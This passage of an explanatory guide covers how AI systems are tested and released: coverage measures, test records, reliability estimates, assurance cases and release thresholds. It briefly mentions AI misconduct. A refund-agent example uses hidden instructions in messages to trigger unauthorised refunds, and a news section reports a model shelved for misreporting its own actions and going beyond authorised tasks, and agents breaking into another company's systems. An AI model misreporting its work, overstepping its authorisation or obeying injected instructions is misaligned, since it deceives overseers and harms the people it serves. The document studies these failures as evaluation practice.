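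Covering every triple would expose this fault. It would take at least 27 tests, because any three factors have 27 combinations, and it could still miss a fault that needs four factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that most failures in the ordinary software they studied depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six. This is some reason to stop at fairly small combinations. It is unclear how far the finding applies to neural networks, which do not follow rules that a programmer wrote one by one.

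A reasonable compromise is to cover all pairs and then add the triples that a knowledgeable person considers dangerous. The shop's risk manager, thinking like a fraudster, might well ask for a thirteenth test that combines an old order, a long conversation and hidden instructions.

### Other ways to count coverage

Combinations are one possible denominator. The measures in this table can give very different figures for the same tests.

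| Measure | What the testers count | What a high figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Planned conditions that they tried at least once | Failures that need two conditions together |
| Pairs or triples | Combinations of two or three values | Failures that need more factors |
| Scenarios | Expected situations with examples in the test data | Situations that nobody expected |
| Attack types | Listed types of attack that they tried | Half-hearted attempts at each type |
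| Share of use | Real requests that fall under the tested conditions | Rare conditions with costly failures |

The last measure relies on an operational profile, a record of how often each operating condition occurs in real use. Suppose the shop tests the 40 most common of its 243 combinations, and these account for 95% of requests. Its coverage is 16% by combinations and 95% by use. The second figure is more relevant to ordinary customers, but it means little for attacks, because a fraudster can deliberately choose an untested combination.

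In the late 2010s researchers hoped to avoid such lists by looking inside the model. Software testers already used a measure called code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Low code coverage is a useful warning because a fault in a line that never ran will go unnoticed. Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed an equivalent for neural networks, called neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into an output. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If a set of photographs activates 870 of a network's 1,000 neurons, neuron coverage is 87%.

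In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a set of tests. They took existing methods for producing adversarial examples and added a reward for activating a wider variety of neurons. Test sets with higher neuron coverage were worse, in that they exposed fewer defects, contained less natural images and produced wrong answers that were more biased towards particular labels.

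One explanation is that the comparison with code is weak, because a line of code usually has an identifiable job, whereas a neuron may contribute to many behaviours. Activating a neuron once checks none of those behaviours. Later work mostly supports the doubts. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated a related study with a larger model and higher-resolution images, and confirmed that coverage-guided methods exposed fewer defects than attacks that calculate which change to the input will do most harm.

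Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the count of active neurons with a measure of how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, and reported that it worked better for identifying diverse tests and finding errors. Measures of a model's internal activity may therefore still be useful, but an organisation has little reason to set a target for the count of active neurons. A firm that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot calculate any of these measures, because it has no access to the neurons.

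### Coverage of open-ended language

Customers can phrase a refund request in unlimited ways, so nobody can say what percentage of possible requests the tests covered. Testers have to measure language coverage against a list that someone has drawn up, such as a list of topics, languages, writing styles or types of attack.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a systematic way to draw up such a list. It uses a table whose rows are abilities, such as understanding negation or names, and whose columns are kinds of test. Some tests check a simple case directly. Others change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as giving the refund customer a different name, or in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, such as stating that the order is 45 days old. Empty cells show the team where it has no tests. In the paper's user study,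 practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. This is good evidence that a structured list helps people think of tests, although the models in the study did much narrower jobs than today's agents.

An organisation with a running service can also compare its tests with real messages. The shop might sort last year's messages by topic and look for topics that no test covers. It could then report that its tests covered 14 of 16 topics and three of nine planned attack types, which a reader can check and dispute, unlike a claim of "good coverage of customer language".

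Red teams sometimes stop when they no longer find new kinds of failure. If the last 200 attempts produced nothing new, the same people using the same methods would probably gain little from another 200. A different team might do much better, so red teams should record who made the attempts and how.

Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft guidance describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suitable for subjective or changing ones. A benchmark here means a standard set of questions with a scoring method. It would be a sensible way to check whether the refund agent applies the 30-day limit, but human graders should judge whether the agent is tactful with an angry customer.

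### How far official advice goes

Official bodies mostly leave organisations to choose their own tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment from 7 August to 6 October, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's objectives. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the stages:

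1. Articulate and organize.
2. Define and construct.
3. Apply and measure.
4. Synthesize and interrogate.

The shop would first state what it wants to know, for example whether strangers can get money they are not owed. It would then build the tests, run them, and ask what the results mean for the launch and what they leave open. Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, says there is no standard list of tests for every system to pass, and he considers this flexibility part of the framework's value. But two firms could follow the four stages and test very different things, so a customer learns little from hearing that a supplier used the method.

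NIST's separate outline for a TEVV standard is similarly general. NIST decided against detailed technical instructions because the field is changing too quickly, and in July 2026, a year after publishing the document, it still listed it as an outline. It intends to give the eventual draft to the committees that write international standards, which may change it.

Those committees already have a series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. These methods are of limited help with language models because, according to NIST, formal verification of large models is generally not achievable. The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems more broadly, and one of its planned parts is on red teaming. Several parts were still in preparation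 in 2025, so buyers should check a part's current status before writing it into a contract.

The UK framework gives more practical help with timing. It assigns qualities such as security and reliability to stages from planning to monitoring, and advises teams to retest whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes. It calls for a minimum baseline for systems that affect the public, but also describes itself as a living tool that departments can adapt.

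Australia's government distinguishes more sharply between what its agencies must do and what they should do. Under *Statement 28*, part of its technical standard for AI, agencies must test response times and resource use under various loads, and test safety measures by deliberately causing faults and entering incorrect or harmful inputs. They must also run stress tests over an extended period, with unusual cases and extreme conditions. Adversarial testing of security and privacy is recommended ("should") but not required.

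An Australian agency could therefore meet every compulsory part of Statement 28 without asking anyone to try to break into its system. The compulsory tests with harmful inputs might expose some of the weaknesses that an attempted break-in would, but working through a list of bad inputs is easier than adapting after each failure, as an attacker does. The lighter requirement may be sensible for an internal tool that only trusted staff can reach, but it seems too weak for an AI agent that controls money and can receive messages from strangers.

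### What a test record contains

Testers set out what they intend to do in the plan, and what they did and found in the record. NIST's outline calls for more explanation in reports on AI than in reports in other fields. Evaluators should explain what they could and could not measure, why they made their choices, and how accurate, general and uncertain the results are. They should also explain how far the results will still apply as time passes and conditions change.

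For the refund agent, all of this fits on one page. The figures below are invented, and a real record would give people's names as well as their jobs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under the 12 planned combinations, agent 1.5 gives acceptable replies in at least 95% of runs and issues no unauthorised refund in any run. The head of customer service set both criteria on 26 October 2026. |
| Versions | Agent 1.5; supplier's model of 1 September; instructions, revision 31; refund tool 2.2; grading rules, revision 4 |
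| Data origin | Two testers wrote the requests, using customer messages from 2025 without personal details. The developers had not seen them. |
| Settings | 100 runs of each combination on 3–5 November, in a copy of the order database, with the supplier's default settings |
| Results | 1,158 of 1,200 replies acceptable: 96.5% (95% interval: 95.3% to 97.4%). Lowest result: test 10, with 87 of 100. No unauthorised refunds, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.25%. |
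| Untested conditions | 231 combinations, including 153 triples of values; other attack types; busy periods; tampering with training data |
| Open failures | The agent quotes the wrong deadline for gifts. The product manager is to repair this by 20 November. |
| Approver | The risk manager has reviewed the tests. The chief operating officer has not yet accepted the residual risk. |

If the supplier replaces its model on 1 December, the version entry will show that the results no longer describe the agent customers are using. The UK framework warns that teams without version control cannot reproduce problems or track quality over time.

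The entry on data origin helps the reviewer judge whether the agent had already seen the test questions, in which case it may do well on them and badly on new ones. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST launched a programme in July that measures models on data NIST keeps separate so that developers cannot train on it. The shop can do something similar on a small scale by keeping the testers' requests in a folder that developers cannot open.

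The interval of 95.3% to 97.4% treats the 1,200 runs as independent and covers only chance variation in further runs of the same 12 combinations. It is little guide to results on the other 231 combinations. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, reports that NIST's statistical guidance similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently. The record also gives the lowest result, because the 96.5% average alone would not show the 13 unacceptable replies in test 10, where a customer asks about an old order in a dictated message with many wrong words.

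The line on untested conditions is probably the most useful to a reviewer. The agent in this record has the three-factor fault described earlier, but the results do not show it. A risk manager who reads that 153 triples remain untested can ask to see them, pick out the one that combines an old order, a long conversation and hidden instructions, and have the testers run it. If the agent pays out, the testers should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged, so that later readers can see what the shop knew on each date.

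### Internal records and public documentation

Outsiders will usually see much less than this. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) propose templates for describing datasets and models to the public in a July NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. They expect internal documentation to be more thorough, since a public document may have to leave out trade secrets, personal information and details that help attackers. Businesses have pressed for such exceptions, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) welcomed them in its comments on an earlier outline.

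The basic template for models has eight main fields. Only the field that identifies the model is required, and evaluation is optional. A more detailed default profile changes evaluation to "recommended", meaning developers should fill it in under most circumstances. The table compares the shop's record with the nearest fields in that profile.

| Shop's internal record | Nearest field for the public | Status in the default profile |
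|---|---|---|
| Versions | Version identifier | Recommended if outsiders can access the model |
| Data origin | Evaluation dataset reference | Recommended |
| Settings | Evaluation methodology | Recommended |
| Results in general | Evaluation metrics and results | Recommended |
| Results under changed conditions or attack | Robustness metrics and results | Optional |
| Uncertainty | Evaluation reliability metrics and results | Optional |
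| Untested conditions | Performance limitations | Recommended if evaluation revealed limits that users might not notice |
| Approver | Review processes | Optional |

A developer could therefore complete every recommended field with ordinary accuracy scores and publish nothing about robustness. The limitations field covers only limits that an evaluation revealed, so a developer who never tested the model on noisy images has no such limit to report. Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to communicate the limitations of their evaluations as well. A conscientious developer would list untested conditions there, but a developer could omit them and still claim to follow the template. The EU AI Act and other laws may require fuller technical documentation, but that goes mainly to authorities.

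The templates are also limited to the model, by which Amironesei and Dunietz mean its structure and parameters. That leaves out everything around the model, including filters that check its output. For the refund agent, this would exclude the instructions, the refund tool and the attachment software, where the most expensive faults are likely to arise.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The disagreement is partly about whether documentation of whole systems is ready for a standard. Amironesei and Dunietz think there is too little literature on it, while the Center says it found several research frameworks. An organisation can start before this is settled, as the shop did by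 recording each part of the agent and its version.

For a firm with no documentation of its own, the templates are still better than nothing. ANSI, the American body that coordinates standards, says in its notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that they are likely to help organisations without the resources to design their own. Such a firm could adopt the fields and make the robustness and uncertainty entries compulsory, because NIST would allow anyone to write a stricter profile.

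### When records become paperwork

Marks, who has spent much of his career on risk assessments, describes how they deteriorate. Questions become boxes to tick, managers sign, and completing the process becomes almost as important as what it was supposed to reveal. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Harel-Canada and colleagues' result with neuron coverage is an example from testing.

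Pair coverage is just as easy to abuse. If the shop's testers skip every test with hidden instructions, they can cover at most 78 of the 90 pairs, or 87%. If somebody then deletes hidden instructions from the plan, covering the same 78 pairs counts as 100%, and the records no longer mention the agent's most dangerous weakness.

Keeping records also takes time that testers could spend on testing. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that documentation uses resources and can slow releases, and that longer documents are harder to keep up to date. But they argue that writing down how the tests relate to the intended use can reveal untested cases, and that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. Both effects are plausible, but they offer no measurements of either. They also report industry's view that standard templates would save effort, which is a prediction by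 interested parties.

The objection is strongest against long forms that nobody reads, and much weaker against a one-page record, because without one a reviewer cannot tell which version the testers used or what they left out. Marks himself does not want less evidence. Before relying on an evaluation, he would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. A reviewer can get these answers only if someone has recorded them.

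A few habits make it harder for the record to become a formality. The reviewer can approve the list of conditions before testing starts, so that any later deletion needs a reason and a signature. The reviewer can also pick one test from each record and ask a colleague to rerun it from the written description alone. Once a year, the firm could check which fields have led anyone to add a test, delay a launch or repair a fault, and consider dropping the rest. It should keep the list of untested conditions even if it has never changed a decision, because the reviewers may not have been reading it.

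## From test results to reliability claims and release decisions

The refund agent gave acceptable replies in 96.5% of tests, but the shop shouldn't expect the same rate with customers. The testers ran each of 12 combinations of conditions 100 times, and real requests won't be spread evenly across them. The agent will probably do better if most customers send short, clear messages about recent orders. It would do worse in a month with many dictated messages about old orders, which it handled badly in test 10.

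### Weighting failures by use

An operational profile makes it possible to get from one to the other:

expected failure rate = sum over conditions of (share of use × failure rate in that condition)

In an invented example, a delivery firm fits its vans with a camera and an image classifier that reads speed-limit signs and shows the limit to the driver. Testers try the classifier on photographs of signs in clear weather, fog and glare. The firm also logs three months of driving to find out how common each condition is.

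| Condition | Photographs | Misread | Failure rate | Share of use | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 8% | 0.16% |
| Glare | 500 | 50 | 10% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Total | 11,500 | 80 | | 100% | 0.45% |

Someone could report three different figures from these tests. The classifier misread 80 of 11,500 photographs, or 0.70%. The plain average of the failure rates for the three conditions is 4.0%. Drivers can expect a failure rate of 0.45%, the only figure that accounts for how often they meet each condition.

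Glare is present in 2% of driving but causes 44% of the failures. Halving the failure rate in glare would lower the overall rate to 0.35%, whereas halving the rate in clear weather would lower it only to about 0.41%.

The total also changes with the seasons. In a month with 78% clear weather, 20% fog and 2% glare, the sum is 0.078% + 0.4% + 0.2%, or about 0.68%. That is about 50% more failures, even though the classifier is unchanged, so a reliability claim has to include the profile it is based on. The method works for weather but not for attacks, because attacks do not make up a stable share of use.

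### From three conditions to thousands of cells

Three conditions are a coarse division, since fog can be thin or thick. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied the same sum to much smaller pieces of the range of possible inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that every input in it should have the same correct label.
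2. Estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell.
3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell by trying random inputs from it.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results, keeping track of the uncertainty in both.

The failure rate in use is λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate in that cell. The operational data needs no labels, so the firm would need the images from the vans' cameras but would not have to identify the sign in each one.

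Zhao and colleagues compared the result with two simpler figures: the ordinary test error and the average failure rate across cells, with every cell counted equally. The second is a kind of robustness score.

| Data | Test error | Cells counted equally | Cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
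| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On the handwritten digits, the unweighted figure was almost three times the weighted one, because the classifier did badly on many kinds of input that rarely occurred in the data. On the small photographs, weighting made little difference because the cells were more equally likely. On the artificial points, weighting made the result worse because the classifier's mistakes were concentrated where the data was dense.

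The weighted figures depend on demanding assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the dataset represented real use, but they acknowledge that this may be false because developers often collect equal amounts of each type of data. Where a cell contained no data, they took the classifier's most common answer as the correct label, which would hide a region where the classifier is consistently wrong. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, so for images they compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most probable cells. The digits alone required 170,000 cells at 0.43 seconds each, or about 20 hours if run one after another.

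Most organisations would do better to start with a few named conditions. Improving robustness can make a system less reliable. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs. Training on adversarial examples made its model more robust, but a measure of its ordinary detection quality fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such a large loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

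### What failure-free tests show

The vans' display does most harm when it shows a limit that is too high. Suppose the firm wants to demonstrate that this error occurs with fewer than 0.1% of signs, and its testers have not yet seen it.

If the true failure rate is p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

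(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. A hundred tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3.0%. The firm would need 2,995 tests without a failure to show a rate below 0.1%, and 29,956 to show one below 0.01%.

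The 95% describes the method. A system that fails 0.1% of the time or more would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the vans' classifier is good enough, which would also depend on what the firm knew about the classifier beforehand.

Even a classifier with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. The firm could instead plan for about 4,740 tests and allow one failure, which gives the same upper bound, but it has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If it begins a new series after each failure and reports only the series that passed, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

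The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Each assumption can easily fail:

- **Independence.** If 3,000 photographs come from 30 short videos, the 100 frames from each video may be almost identical. In the worst case they are worth only 30 tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%.
- **Representativeness.** A random sample of 2,995 signs would include about 60 in glare. Sixty tests without a failure leave room for a failure rate of up to 4.9% in glare, even though the overall bound is 0.1%. If the testers only went out in clear weather, they would have no evidence about glare at all.
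- **An unchanged system.** If developers replace the model after 2,000 tests, only the remaining 995 apply to the new one. The bound for it is 0.30%.

The 0.25% figure for unauthorised refunds in the refund agent's record is an upper bound of the same kind. At 40,000 requests a year, it would still allow about 100 unauthorised refunds. The shop cannot rely even on that limit, because its testers did not sample the 12 combinations from real requests.

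### Setting out an assurance case

Checking the arithmetic above does not show whether the assumptions hold. An assurance case addresses this by linking a claim about a system to the evidence for it in a structured argument. According to Dong and colleagues, UK regulations require one for nuclear power. In the notation they use, an argument supports a claim by dividing it into smaller claims, which are divided in turn until evidence can support each one directly.

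The delivery firm's top claim might be that version 2 of the classifier misreads fewer than 0.5% of signs in the vans' current area. The firm would argue that the failure rate in use is the average of the failure rates under each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. It therefore has to support the claims in this table.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
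| The profile matches the vans' driving | Three months of logs | The logs include no winter months |
| The failure rates are right for each condition | Results on 11,500 photographs that developers had not seen | All the fog photographs come from one morning |
| The vans run the version that the testers used | Version numbers read from each van | Two vans missed the last update |
| A rate below 0.5% is low enough | A trial of how well drivers read the same signs | Drivers may look less carefully once they have a display |

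Dong and colleagues begin with the claim that a system is "acceptably safe", which they consider too vague to test. They replace it with the claim that the system meets its safety requirements, and add a separate claim, which is easy to forget, that meeting those requirements makes the system safe enough.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives more detailed instructions. AMLAS, which comes from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component alongside the component. Each of its six stages ends with a template argument for the team to fill in.

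| Stage | What the team has to justify |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the component |
| Requirements | How those translate into measurable performance and robustness |
| Data | Whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Learning | Why the developers chose this model and these settings |
| Verification | Whether the model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw |
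| Deployment | Whether the requirements still hold inside the real system |

At the requirements stage, the team turns general aims into robustness claims. In one example, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. The team restates this as a requirement to detect any person in a defined area, in any pose and across a stated range of lighting, with at least 0.93 accuracy. AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every such requirement, carried out by people sufficiently independent of the developers.

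Hawkins and colleagues also want results expressed in terms that a safety engineer can use. A mathematical proof that a classifier's answer stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than 0.06 is little evidence of how the classifier will perform in rain. They are less cautious about neuron coverage, which they list among their examples of verification evidence, but later doubts about that measure are a reason to leave it out.

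*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. Producing that much evidence is a lot of work for a firm with three developers. The first version of AMLAS concentrates on models trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. An organisation could use its six stages for a language-model agent, but would have to write many of the requirements and tests itself.

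AMLAS takes the safety targets for the whole system as given. Dong and colleagues show how to derive a classifier's required failure rate from such a target, using a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. Experts first identify what could go wrong at each connection between components, such as a late or incorrect value. In one chain of events, the classifier mislabels an object, and the vehicle navigates erratically and comes too close to the equipment it is inspecting. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, and uses it to calculate how often each component may fail.

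A fault tree for the vans might show that a driver is misled only if the display shows too high a limit and the driver fails to notice. If the display does this for 0.1% of signs and drivers overlook one such error in ten, they are misled at 0.01% of signs. But multiplying the two rates is correct only if the failures are unrelated. In fog, the driver may be unable to see the sign just when the classifier is most likely to misread it.

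Dong and colleagues' examples show that a team can apply the whole method, but not that safety cases of this kind prevent accidents. Showing that would require comparing organisations that use them with similar ones that do not.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that this bias has contributed to severe accidents. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the same concern about developers of the most advanced AI models, who may try to show that their system is safe rather than find out whether it is.

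*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which advocates assurance cases, accepts that confirmation bias is a natural concern. It describes outside reviewers as a good defence, but says they usually arrive near the end of the work. It therefore proposes that teams look throughout the work for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case, and record each one with its answer. Reviewers can go further and write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim.

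*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from undercutting defeaters, which weaken the support for it. A check showing that the vans misread 3% of signs last month would rebut the claim of 0.5%. If the fog photographs all came from one morning, the claim would be undercut, although the classifier might still be good enough. The firm should respond to a rebuttal by changing the system or the claim, but it may be able to answer an undercutting defeater by collecting better evidence.

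*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes letting developers argue for their system as strongly as they can, and balancing this with a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. One example it gives is that evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure, which fits what red teamers in China said about their managers.

The search for defeaters can be biased. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search depends on each reviewer's expertise and can become superficial. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a standard form for recording each doubt, the parts of the case it affects and its source. The source matters because a doubt that arose from a real incident usually deserves more attention than one raised only in discussion.

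There is also disagreement about how much confidence to draw from answered defeaters. Twenty answered objections might mean that the case held up under hard questioning, or that reviewers raised only easy ones. The count doesn't show which, so a sceptical reader should look at what the objections were and who raised them.

The objection about bias is a good reason not to treat a finished assurance case as proof, but a weaker reason to do without one, because people can be just as biased when they write an ordinary test report. If the delivery firm reported only the 0.45% figure, nothing would prompt readers to ask where the fog photographs came from. Practitioners have used defeaters on real systems, but we can't tell from this how many faults the practice catches. An assurance case is probably worth the effort where failures would be serious and somebody with no stake in the launch has time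 to look for flaws in it.

### Choosing a release threshold

A release threshold is an acceptance criterion that decides whether a system may go into use. For risk targets, Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking at the performance of an existing system, at safety standards, and at the views of users and experts. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators already use:

- UK law asks organisations to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the cost and effort of reducing it further.
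- French railway law asks for a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- American regulators ask makers of new medical devices to show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.
- Under a principle called minimum endogenous mortality, a new system should not add significantly to the risks of the group with the lowest natural death rate.

These principles can lead to different decisions. Suppose the vans' old sign reader failed on 0.6% of signs. The new one fails on 0.45%, so it is at least as safe. But if a £15 hood on the camera would halve the failures in glare, the firm has not yet reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

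Dong and colleagues think average human performance is a promising standard for many AI systems. For their underwater vehicle, they lacked data on how often human divers and remote operators fail, and they urge the industry to collect it. Where such data exist, the type of error matters as well as the number. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that sorts patients with eye disease by urgency. The model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, while one of the specialists who judged the same cases made that error 20 times. Other specialists may do better or worse, so comparing the model with one person is not enough.

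The firm needs a separate threshold for each serious type of error. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70. If one threshold covers both, a classifier could meet it by making fewer of the less harmful errors, even if it made more of the dangerous ones.

Thresholds should also allow for uncertainty. The firm's estimate of 0.45% is below its limit of 0.5%, but it comes from a limited number of photographs and has a standard error of about 0.053 percentage points from sampling. Even if the shares of use are exactly right, the 95% upper bound is roughly 0.45% + 1.645 × 0.053%, or 0.54%. If the limit applies to the upper bound, the classifier fails. With the same failure rates, the firm would need about three times as many photographs to bring the bound down to 0.5%.

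A limit on the upper bound of the failure rate is more cautious than a limit on the estimate alone. A classifier that passes 20 tests out of 20 has an estimated failure rate of zero, although its true rate could be as high as 14%. Limiting the upper bound also gives firms more reason to test thoroughly, since a firm with a good product can pass by collecting more evidence.

### Releasing with conditions

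If the delivery firm switches the display off in glare, all the remaining use is in clear weather or fog. The expected failure rate falls to (0.09% + 0.16%) ÷ 0.98, or about 0.26%, and the upper bound falls to 0.33%. The classifier then meets the limit, and drivers read the signs themselves when the sun is low.

This requires a glare detector, which also has to be tested. If the detector misses one case in ten, the display stays on in glare for 0.2% of driving, which would raise the expected failure rate only slightly, to about 0.27%. The firm would also have to check that drivers notice when the display is off.

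AMLAS describes several other forms of cautious release. A hospital might use an eye-disease model for six months while clinicians still make the final decisions. Experienced drivers can try a lane-following system on a test track before it goes on public roads. In a shadow deployment, the new system receives real inputs while an established one stays in control. The firm could run the new classifier in its vans this way, record what it would have displayed, and learn about the failure rates and the profile without misleading any driver.

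The conditions attached to a release can weaken over time. Clinicians who have seen a model give the right answer 200 times may stop checking it, and a restriction that annoys users may lapse unnoticed. A conditional release should therefore have an end date, after which the system goes out of use unless somebody reviews the evidence and renews the permission. The people with authority to block a release should also be able to end a conditional one.

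### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said publicly on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because of internal test results, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

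The model improved on its predecessor in other ways, writing better and handling complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". OpenAI evidently did not let the improvements make up for these failures, which might have happened if it had combined everything into a single score.

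The press accounts give no threshold, failure rate or number of tests, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had fixed a criterion beforehand or judged the results as they came in. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, that summer. This one decision shows that internal tests can stop an important product, but not how often they do.

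OpenAI gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian news report based on Reuters. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model in later GPT-6 models. If it does, those models will need their own tests, because further training could remove the faults or add others.

### Monitoring after release

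A release decision rests on assumptions that may later become false. AMLAS requires teams to monitor the important ones and to plan a response. For instance, if developers built a pedestrian detector only for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. Teams must also predict the model's mistakes and monitor its outputs for them. They can compare incoming data with the training data, since large differences are a sign of distribution shift.

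The weather is the easiest thing for the delivery firm to monitor. With the display off in glare, the upper bound on the failure rate reaches 0.5% when fog makes up about 14% of driving, so the firm can set an alarm at that level before winter starts. In a month with 20% fog, the expected failure rate would be 0.49% and the upper bound 0.64%. More photographs would hardly help at that point, so the firm would have to improve the classifier or switch the display off in thick fog.

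Monitoring failures directly is harder, because somebody has to find out what each sign really said. If the firm checked a random 1,000 signs a month, it would expect two or three misreadings at a failure rate of 0.26%, so it might set an alarm at seven. While the rate stayed at 0.26%, the alarm would sound by chance in fewer than 2% of months. But if the rate rose to 0.49%, the alarm would still sound in only about one month in five. Small samples are therefore poor at catching a gradual decline, though they work well for a sudden breakdown.

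Customer complaints can add to these checks, but they are not a random sample. A driver will probably report a display that shows 20 mph on a motorway, but one who trusts a display showing 40 in a 30 zone may never know it was wrong.

### When to test again

AMLAS requires teams to repeat its deployment stage for every update. An organisation can go further and agree before release on which events will trigger a new test, so that nobody has to argue for one when everyone is busy.

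| Trigger | Example from the vans | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The supplier sends version 3 | Run the whole plan again and restart the count of failure-free tests |
| New data | Fog exceeds 14% of driving | Recalculate the failure rate and test more in fog |
| New use | The firm expands into a country with different signs | Write a new claim and a new test plan |
| Incident | A van shows 70 at a 40 mph sign | Restrict the display, reproduce the failure and look for similar ones |

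Repeating every test after every small update can be expensive. A firm whose supplier updates a model each week could not run 2,995 new tests by hand each time. It might automate most of them, accept updates only once a quarter, or run a short set weekly and the full set before any major change. A short set can show that an update has broken something obvious, but 100 tests without a failure still leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

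The firm needs a sensible definition of an incident. If the vans read 10,000 signs a day, a failure rate of 0.26% means 26 misreadings a day, and the firm cannot investigate each one as if it were unexpected. It should treat a misreading as an incident if it is of a dangerous type, if it caused harm, or if such errors have become more frequent than the tests predicted.

After an incident, developers will want to train the classifier on the photographs that exposed the fault, but photographs used for training are poor evidence that the repair works. The test lead should give developers some of the photographs, keep the rest for testing, and collect new ones of similar signs before deciding whether to switch the display back on.

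## From test results to security assurance

Weighted failure rates work for the delivery firm's vans because the weather does not depend on which photographs the classifier misreads. A security claim needs a different argument, since attackers base their choices on what makes the classifier fail.

### Why the share of attacks resisted is misleading

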